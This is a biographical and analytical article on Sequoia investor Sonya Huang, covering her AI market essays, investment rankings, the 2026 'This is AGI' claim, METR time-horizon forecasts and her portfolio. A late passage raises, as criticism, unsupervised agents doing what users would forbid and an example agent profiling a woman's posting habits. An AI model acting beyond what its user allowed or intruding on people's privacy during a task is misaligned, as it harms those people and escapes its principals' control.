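Their main example was Sierra, whose software answers customers' questions on company websites. Sierra charges for each case the software resolves and passes the rest to a human. Charging per employee would make little sense, because a customer that needed fewer support staff would pay less. They wrote that companies whose mistakes are harder to catch could begin with a copilot and remove the human once the software had proved reliable.

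Huang and Grady valued the move to cloud software at $350 billion and said that AI companies could pursue the services market, worth trillions. The comparison assumes that much of what customers now pay people will go to the companies that replace them. McGrew doubted this when he came on the podcast the following year. He argued that lawyers are expensive because there are few of them, but once a model can do legal work, the supply is effectively infinite. Rival startups can use the same model, so competition should push the price of an agent down toward the cost of computing. Huang asked him whether application companies would make any money selling agents, and also asked, "where would you tell us to invest?"

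Suppose a company pays $6 for an employee to handle a support case, and software can do it for 50 cents. If only one vendor had such software, it might charge $4. With ten competent vendors, the price might be nearer $1, and the customer would keep most of the $6. The trillions would then measure the savings and be a poor estimate of what software companies could earn.

Huang and Grady's partial answer was that people would buy more services if they were cheaper. Companies used to pay for penetration tests, which are simulated attacks on their own computers, only when they had to, because skilled testers are expensive. XBOW was automating the tests, so a company might run them continuously. Whether the argument works depends on how much more people buy as the price falls. Companies could buy many more security tests, but the number of customer complaints limits how much customer support they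 need.

They also defended application companies by pointing to the "cognitive architecture", the code that determines when to call a model, what information to give it and what to do with the result. They argued that real-world work is messy and differs from company to company, and that leading researchers don't much want to learn the details of insurance claims or legal filings. McGrew largely agreed. He thought startups were safest where they had to understand a business deeply, and in danger where the product was one person talking to a computer. He named coding as a field all the leading laboratories wanted.

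By October, Huang and Grady were less sure that established software companies would withstand AI. When Sequoia's limited partners had asked whether AI would destroy the cloud companies the firm already owned, Sequoia's partners at first said no, because those companies could use the same models and already had the customers. Huang and Grady now wondered whether they were underestimating how much a company must change to build AI products well.

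### Where venture capital should go

Huang and Grady ended by ranking the parts of the AI industry for investors like themselves.

| Rank | Part of the industry | Their judgment in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Applications | The most interesting for venture capital; about 20 companies with $1 billion in revenue came out of the cloud transition and another 20 out of mobile |
| 2 | Developer tools and infrastructure software | Attractive; about 15 such companies came out of the cloud transition |
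| Left mainly to others | Foundation models | For the largest cloud companies and for financial investors "wowed by science" |
| Left mainly to others | Infrastructure, such as chips and data centers | A "terrible place for venture capitalists to be" |

The numbers favor applications only slightly, and they count winners but not how many companies failed in each group or how much investors paid, both of which an investor needs to estimate a return. The advice against models is also awkward from a firm that had invested in OpenAI in 2021, and Huang's 2026 investments in laboratories and chips went against the bottom half of the ranking.

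### The 2025 talk and ChatGPT's daily users

Huang's report at the next AI Ascent, in May 2025, was more cheerful. She said that AI applications were retaining users better and that coding had reached "screaming product-market fit", according to Sequoia Capital, which released a video of the opening talks as *AI's Trillion-Dollar Opportunity* (2025). Hamamoto (2026) adds in *AI at the Frontier*, an account written with the help of AI, that she thought voice products had become convincing and that gains from pre-training were slowing, while reasoning, synthetic data and tool use were opening other routes to progress.

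Accounts differ on what she said about daily use. Hamamoto reports her saying that AI applications in general were approaching Reddit's ratio of daily to monthly users. TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's Sonya Huang on AI application layer winners* (2025), a machine-written summary of an interview a week after the conference, reports her saying that ChatGPT's ratio had risen from about 14 percent to Reddit's level and was approaching Google's.

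Independent figures support most of the claim about ChatGPT. According to Sensor Tower's *State of AI Apps 2025* (2025), the average user opened the app on about 13 days a month in mid-2025, similar to Reddit and X. That is a ratio of about 43 percent (13 ÷ 30). The research firm Yipit put it at 36 percent, according to a16z. Both figures are more than double the 14 percent in *Act Two*. The comparison with Google is less well supported, because Google's users opened its app on more than 18 days a month.

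The increase eases the main worry of the 2023 essay, at least for the largest product. It is weaker evidence about the startups that Huang and Grady had told investors to prefer. Google's Gemini was at only 21 percent by Yipit's measure, and ChatGPT belongs to a company that trains its own models. Huang seems to have seen this problem, since she asked McGrew how much of the application market the model companies would win.

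### LangChain, Magic, Zed, fal and Mercury

Huang's profile page lists three companies that Sequoia first backed in 2024 and two that it first backed in 2025. Her role is well documented for four of these five. NFX's *Investing Profile*, an investor database entry that includes companies Sequoia first backed in 2026, lists her board seats at those four as current.

| Company | What it does | Sequoia's first investment | Huang's recorded role |
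|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Software framework for building applications on language models | Early, 2024 | Led the Series A and joined the board (NFX) |
| Magic | Trains its own models to build an AI software engineer | Growth, 2024 | On her profile page |
| Zed | Code editor in which people and AI work together | Growth, 2024 | Board member (NFX) |
| fal | Runs models that generate video, images and audio | Growth, 2025 | Board member (NFX) |
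| Mercury | Banking services for startups and small businesses | Growth, 2025 | Board member (NFX); led or co-led (INBOUND) |

LangChain is the investment most clearly Huang's. She is the only partner named on Sequoia Capital's *Harrison Chase*, a page about LangChain's founder, and she wrote the investment announcement. LangChain is also the investment closest to the ideas in her essays. It gives developers ready-made parts for connecting a model to documents and tools and for controlling the order of the steps. Chase explained "custom cognitive architectures" in the first episode of Training Data, four months before Huang and Grady made the idea their main defense of application companies. The risk to LangChain, which Huang and Grady described themselves, is that developers' clever techniques become part of the models.

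Magic fits the ranking worst because its product, an AI engineer meant to feel like a co-worker, is an application, but the company trains frontier models to build it. It therefore competes with OpenAI and Anthropic in two expensive fields, including the one McGrew said every laboratory wanted. Zed is a more modest bet on coding, since a good editor can be useful whichever company's model writes the code.

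fal sells inference, as Fireworks does, but for video, images and sound. Its founders explained on Sequoia Capital's podcast that video models present a completely different optimization problem. A text model produces its answer one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time fetching the model's weights from memory. A video model processes a whole clip repeatedly, so the calculation itself is usually the limit. A company that specializes in one kind of model therefore can't simply take over the other's work.

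Mercury has little to do with the argument about AI. None of the other four is a startup that builds on other companies' models and sells finished work to an industry, the kind of company Huang and Grady ranked first. This partly reflects how Sequoia divides its work. INBOUND describes Huang's focus as AI, data and infrastructure, so other partners may have handled more of the application investments.

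## Declaring AGI and funding laboratories and chips, 2026

Huang and Grady wrote in Sequoia Capital's *2026: This is AGI*, in January 2026, that "AGI is here, now". Their evidence was long-horizon agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and correct their own mistakes. Programmers were already using them, and Huang and Grady expected other professions to follow within the year. Sequoia invested that year in Anthropic, several smaller laboratories and a chip company. In 2024, the pair had told venture capitalists to leave these kinds of business to others.

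### A definition for investors

Huang and Grady define AGI as "the ability to figure things out". In their account, this takes three ingredients:

1. Knowledge, which a model gets from pre-training. It made ChatGPT possible in 2022.
2. Reasoning, which comes from inference-time compute. It arrived with o1 in late 2024.
3. Iteration, which means trying something, noticing that it has failed and trying something else. They dated this to the previous few weeks, when Claude Code and other coding agents had become good enough.

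They described two ways of keeping a model on task for longer. Laboratories train the model itself with reinforcement learning, while application companies build an agent harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. For example, a harness can condense the record of a long task before it becomes too long for the model to take in at once. But one of the three well-made harnesses they named, Claude Code, comes from Anthropic, which also trains the model. Models and applications had still not separated in the way Huang and Grady predicted in 2022.

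Their main example is a founder who asks an agent to find someone to run developer relations, the job of winning over outside programmers. The agent searches LinkedIn, finds hundreds of people and decides that job titles don't show who is good. It then searches YouTube for conference talks, keeps the speakers whose talks drew a response, and checks which of them have a real following on Twitter, which leaves about a dozen. Three of them have been posting less, so they may be losing interest in their jobs. One has just changed jobs and another runs a newly funded company. The third works for a company that has just laid off marketing staff, and the agent drafts her an email, finishing 31 minutes after it started.

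The story illustrates what iteration means, but not how well agents do it. Huang and Grady don't name the founder or say whether the candidate replied, and people post less for many reasons besides boredom at work. They admit that agents "still fail" by inventing facts, losing track of the task and sometimes heading confidently in the wrong direction, and they call these failures "increasingly fixable".

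Huang and Grady's definition sets no level of difficulty or success rate, so it is hard to say what result would have shown that AGI had not arrived. They also write that agents can work for hours on their own, as people do, and later that today's agents can "probably work reliably for ~30 minutes". Both claims may be true if the longer runs often fail, but then 30 minutes is the better guide to what a customer can depend on.

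They also had money at stake. Their list of agents a company could already "hire" includes GPT-5.2 from OpenAI and the chip designers from Ricursive, two companies Sequoia had invested in, and Claude, whose developer Sequoia was backing that month. Harrison Chase of LangChain and Noam Brown of OpenAI reviewed drafts. If founders believe AGI has arrived, more of them will start companies for Sequoia to fund, and the shares Sequoia already owns may become more valuable.

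Huang and Grady anticipated the complaint that their definition was loose. "We are investors", they wrote, adding that they had no moral authority to offer a technical definition and cared about effects on business. That is a fair answer, and it discloses their interest, but they still have that interest. Readers who see only the title also won't learn that Huang and Grady mean something much weaker by AGI than most researchers do.

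Huang narrowed the claim further in an interview that month, according to TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's Pat Grady and Sonya Huang declare AGI has arrived* (2026). She said she and Grady meant that founders could build important companies with existing models, even if all research stopped. They were not predicting superintelligence or AI that improves itself without limit. She worried about young people who thought AGI would soon solve everything and saw no reason to build anything. She also expected agents to start choosing software for their users, since Claude Code was already recommending particular databases and hosting services. Software companies would then have to get agents as well as buyers to choose their products.

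### Testing the forecast

In the essay, Huang and Grady forecast dates by starting from 30 minutes of reliable work and assuming that this would double about every seven months. An eight-hour day is 16 times as long, so reaching it would take four doublings, or 28 months, until May 2028. The table extends the calculation, counting a year as 2,000 working hours, and adds a faster doubling time of 3.6 months.

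| Length of task | Doublings from 30 minutes | Date in the essay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 4 | 2028 | 2028 | 2027 |
| A year | 12 | 2034 | 2033 | 2029 |
| A century | 18.6 | 2037 | 2036 | 2031 |

The seven-month figure came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. To calculate a model's time horizon, METR rates each task by how long a human expert needs to complete it, then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, or 80 percent of the time for a stricter version, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The recruiting agent's 31 minutes are instead the time the agent ran, and a human recruiter might have needed days, so the example doesn't illustrate the quantity in the forecast.

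When Huang and Grady's essay came out, the best model had a 50 percent horizon of about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Their figure of 30 minutes was much lower, which is defensible if "reliably" means succeeding far more than half the time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The increase from five hours to forty in ten months was eightfold, whereas doubling every seven months would have produced less than a threefold increase.

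The forecast was therefore too slow, at least on this measure. Huang and Grady had admitted to the same error in 2023. Cotra, who works at METR, also found by March that her January predictions were much too conservative.

The exact numbers are uncertain because METR had few very long tasks. For a model with a central estimate of 12 hours, Cotra gives a range of 5.3 to 66. METR has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still describe capabilities as getting harder to measure. Doubling a task's length also doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Models needed little improvement to get through that range,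 so a trend that includes it could exaggerate how fast they will progress to longer tasks, though so far their progress has sped up.

The more serious problem for the essay is that models still do badly at tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Their gains are largest in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Picking one person to recruit is much more like designing tests or scoring arguments than like coding or mathematics.

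### The year of agents

Sequoia held its fourth AI Ascent on April 20, 2026, with more than 150 founders and researchers. According to Sequoia Capital, Huang called 2026 the year of agents and said three ingredients had come together: models, tools and harnesses. These are the parts a developer has to assemble, whereas the January list had described what an agent must be able to do.

Hunter G gives more detail on the joint keynote in *Sequoia's 'This is AGI' talk, distilled* but doesn't identify who said what, so the passages on agents are only probably Huang's. The speakers said that models could now stay on task for hours, up from tens of minutes a year before. They described a scale that runs from software that completes a programmer's line, through agents that start other agents in the background, to "dark factories" that produce code with no human involved. They argued that agents wouldn't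 kill ordinary business software, because more agents would mean more users for it. They also said that hiring an agent was better than hiring a person in every respect, which is hard to reconcile with METR's results on judgment.

### Three theses

Huang's partner page, in a version from 2026, sorts her investments under three theses.

The first is training, or "scaling intelligence". She calls OpenAI and Anthropic the leaders but thinks small teams with enough computing power can also advance the field. Ineffable Intelligence, led by reinforcement learning researcher David Silver, is trying to build a system that learns entirely from experience, without pre-training or a language model. Standard Intelligence, whose team members are 19 to 21 years old, trains its models on raw video of computer screens, much as Tesla trains its driving software on video from the road.

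Ineffable is an interesting choice for Huang, who had just named pre-training as the first ingredient of AGI. If Silver succeeds, that list of ingredients was wrong, or at least described only one route. An investor can reasonably back both routes, and a seed investment in the less likely one costs little compared with a stake in OpenAI.

The second thesis concerns inference, and Huang's companies in this area are Fireworks AI, which Sequoia has backed since 2022, and the chip company Etched. Fireworks now presents itself as a way for companies to own their AI instead of renting it from a laboratory. Sequoia reports on Huang's page that Fireworks serves "1 Quintillion tokens per month". That is about 125 million tokens a month for every person on Earth, so Huang may have meant a quadrillion, which is a thousandth as many.

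Her third thesis is deploying AI in hospitals, schools, public safety and cybersecurity. She names no companies for this thesis, although applications came first in the 2024 ranking.

| First backed in 2026 | What it does | Stage | Place in the 2024 ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trains the Claude models | Growth | Foundation models: leave to others |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Trains a system that learns from experience | Seed | Foundation models: leave to others |
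| Standard Intelligence | Trains models on screen video | Early | Foundation models: leave to others |
| Corma | Trains models for defensive cybersecurity | Seed | Foundation models, for one field |
| Etched | Builds chips and clusters for inference | Growth | Infrastructure: "terrible place" for venture capital |
| Preview | Platform for professional AI video production | Seed | Applications: most interesting |

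Of the six investments, only Preview clearly belongs to the group that Huang and Grady ranked first. Huang and James Flynn wrote the announcement of that investment, according to Sequoia Capital. Her investments had never matched the ranking very well, since they already included OpenAI, Keen Technologies and Magic, all of which train models, but in 2026 a larger share fell outside the top-ranked group. Three of the six are also seed investments, an unusual number for a partner whose page still labels her "Growth".

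### Etched: a second chance

Gavin Uberti, Robert Wachen and Chris Zhu started Etched while they were Harvard students living in a dorm room. Sequoia was one of the first firms they approached for seed money, and Uberti met partners from the firm in 2023, according to The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders*. Sequoia didn't invest. Chips are a notoriously difficult business for a startup, and the founders had never run a company.

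When Etched was raising its Series C, it was Sequoia's turn to court the founders. Wachen flew with Grady, Huang and Doug Leone, a former leader of the firm, and visited the Los Angeles home of another partner, Shaun Maguire. Lin took a group of partners to Etched's headquarters in San Jose to look at the chip designs. Sequoia invested in 2026, and Etched is now on Huang's list.

In 2019, Huang had recommended taking a fresh look at missed companies. Sequoia was now doing so, but at a higher price, because Series C shares normally cost far more than seed shares. It could now inspect designs that had barely existed in 2023, and it had better evidence of demand. Huang writes that the founders foresaw a shortage of computing power, in which the best system would be the one producing the most intelligence per watt.

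A chip made only for inference can leave out circuits that a general-purpose GPU needs for other work, and so use less energy for each answer. But such a chip is risky because it takes years to develop, and AI methods can change in the meantime. For example, if the approach of Ineffable, a company in Huang's portfolio, displaced language models, hardware designed around them could lose much of its value.

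### Backing rivals

In January 2026, Sequoia joined an Anthropic funding round led by GIC and Coatue, according to The Next Web's *Sequoia raises $7 billion for its biggest-ever late-stage fund*, which describes this as a break with the venture capital convention against backing competitors. Sequoia went on to put more than $2 billion into Anthropic during the year and invested heavily in OpenAI's $122 billion round, according to Colliander.

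The convention exists because investors see confidential plans and are supposed to help a company beat its rivals. It matters less when the investor has a small stake and no board seat, and very large companies may care more about money than exclusivity. A firm can reduce the conflict by giving each company a different partner. But Huang writes that she works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and she doesn't explain on her page how she keeps their affairs separate. She also works with several smaller laboratories that hope to overtake them.

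Her part in the Anthropic investment is otherwise unclear, though other firms, not Sequoia, led the January round. There is better evidence for her role in the Ineffable deal, which she and Lin led from San Francisco, according to 凤凰网's *红杉资本关闭伦敦办公室撤离欧洲* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The summary mistakenly calls Huang a co-head of the firm.

Anthropic went public in November 2026. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Including the extra shares that the underwriting banks had an option to buy, the total was about $93.5 billion, based on the 1.127 billion shares at $83 each that Anthropic (2026) reports. Sequoia's profit will depend on what it paid in each purchase and the price at which it sells, but it would probably have made more by investing earlier. Colliander writes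 that in 2024 Sequoia warned of an AI bubble and stayed out of two OpenAI funding rounds, with OpenAI valued at $157 billion.

### Own your intelligence

After AI Ascent, Sequoia invited about 80 founders and AI leaders to San Francisco to discuss whether companies should stop renting some of their AI. In *Own Your Intelligence: Opening Remarks*, Huang adapted a cryptocurrency slogan into "not your weights, not your product". Companies that use Claude or GPT send their requests to the laboratory's computers and pay for each one, while those that download an open-weight model can run it anywhere and keep training it.

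Huang gave four reasons to switch:

- Cost: a successful AI product runs up large bills, because every use costs money.
- Speed: a small model can complete a programmer's line faster than a large one.
- Performance: a model trained further on a company's own data can now beat the best general models in that company's field.
- Control: the company no longer depends on a supplier that may also become a competitor.

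The written version, Sequoia Capital's *Own Your Intelligence: A How-To Guide*, starts with evals, which are sets of tasks that measure whether a system does its job. The legal AI company Harvey has built one with more than 1,200 tasks and 75,000 grading criteria. The guide recommends improving the harness next, and only then changing the model, using the lightest method that works. If the model lacks facts, a company can supply documents. If it is too slow or expensive, the company can distill it by training a smaller model to imitate it. Finally, the guide recommends turning each task the system fails in use into a new test.

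This last step revives the data flywheel of 2022, which Huang and Grady listed among their errors a year later. Huang responds that open models have improved. In the past, a company could spend months training an open model, only for the next frontier model to wipe out the gain. Now it can start close to the frontier, which reduces the problem, but a large enough advance by the laboratories could still make the work worthless.

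The advice fits awkwardly with Sequoia's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, which make money by renting out models. Huang said she was "definitely not" telling companies to leave them, and she praised both as partners. Yet she warned of a future in which a single AI runs more and more of the world's economy as a black box and absorbs everyone's data. That future could make the winning laboratory's owners, possibly including Sequoia, very rich.

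The portfolio makes sense because Sequoia gains through the laboratories if companies rent models, and through Fireworks and LangChain, whose founders both taught workshops at the event, if companies own them. Huang's advice is harder to judge. She gives specific reasons and acknowledges that owning a model means more work and possibly worse results, but a founder should know that she had invested in the suppliers. She also said that she was "not technical" and that the audience should be skeptical of her roadmap.

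The independence is also limited because the open models she recommends, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, are Chinese. According to an essay published under Sequoia Capital's name, a company controls the version it has downloaded but depends on Chinese laboratories for the next one. Huang had defined sovereign AI as having no external dependencies.

### Alignment, regulation and distrust

In 2022, Huang and Grady wrote two sentences about the risks of generative AI. Her page now twice mentions alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. She lists it with brain-computer interfaces as a new frontier she enjoys discussing with friends, and she praises Standard Intelligence's team for caring about it. She does not say in either place what she thinks the danger is or what a laboratory should do about it.

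*This is AGI* treats agents' failures as reliability problems. Huang and Grady don't discuss misuse, or what happens when an unsupervised agent does something its user would have forbidden. Even their harmless example raises such questions, because the agent studies a woman's posting habits to guess whether she is unhappy at work.

Huang came closest to addressing regulation at the San Francisco event, where she welcomed a campaign to keep open-weight models available in the United States. Her argument that AI should have many owners is partly political, concerning concentrated power, and is her most developed one about how AI could harm society.

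Huang writes on her page that "AI is a hated technology outside Silicon Valley". Her remedy is for founders to learn an industry well and earn its customers' trust, and she says every industry deserves "responsible diffusion". That may help a hospital choose a supplier, but it doesn't answer people who object to AI because they expect to lose their jobs to it, and a keynote about agents being better hires than people is unlikely to calm that fear.

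### Sequoia after Botha

Huang's busiest year of AI investing came after Lin and Grady replaced Botha as Sequoia's leaders in November 2025, following what The Next Web calls a surprise vote. Grady was her co-author, and Lin later led the Ineffable investment with her. The new leaders wanted more of the AI investing she was already doing and had more money for it, including the $7 billion late-stage fund.

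On November 4, 2026, Sequoia's seven general partners signed a memo called "The Sequoia of Tomorrow". According to Dina, they wrote that two decades of expansion had created a hierarchy that "crept over into the investing team". They merged the early and growth teams and closed two programs: the Arc accelerator, which trained new startups, and Scouts, which gave outsiders money to invest for the firm.

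Some people familiar with Sequoia see the changes as an admission that it had missed much of the AI boom. Another told the Financial Times that the new leaders were erasing Sequoia's heritage and making it hard to distinguish from its rivals, Colliander writes. The commentator at 投中网 worried that checks on the partners had been lost. Until recently, Sequoia appointed a devil's advocate to look for flaws when a proposed investment got general scores of 7 or 8. The memo doesn't explain which safeguards remain.

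The merger of the teams suits Huang, who had already been making seed investments under a growth title. It is unclear whether she is a general partner, because press accounts of the memo identify Lin and Grady as the leaders but don't list all seven signatories. Bloomberg reported that week that she was still at Sequoia in San Francisco, according to 凤凰网.
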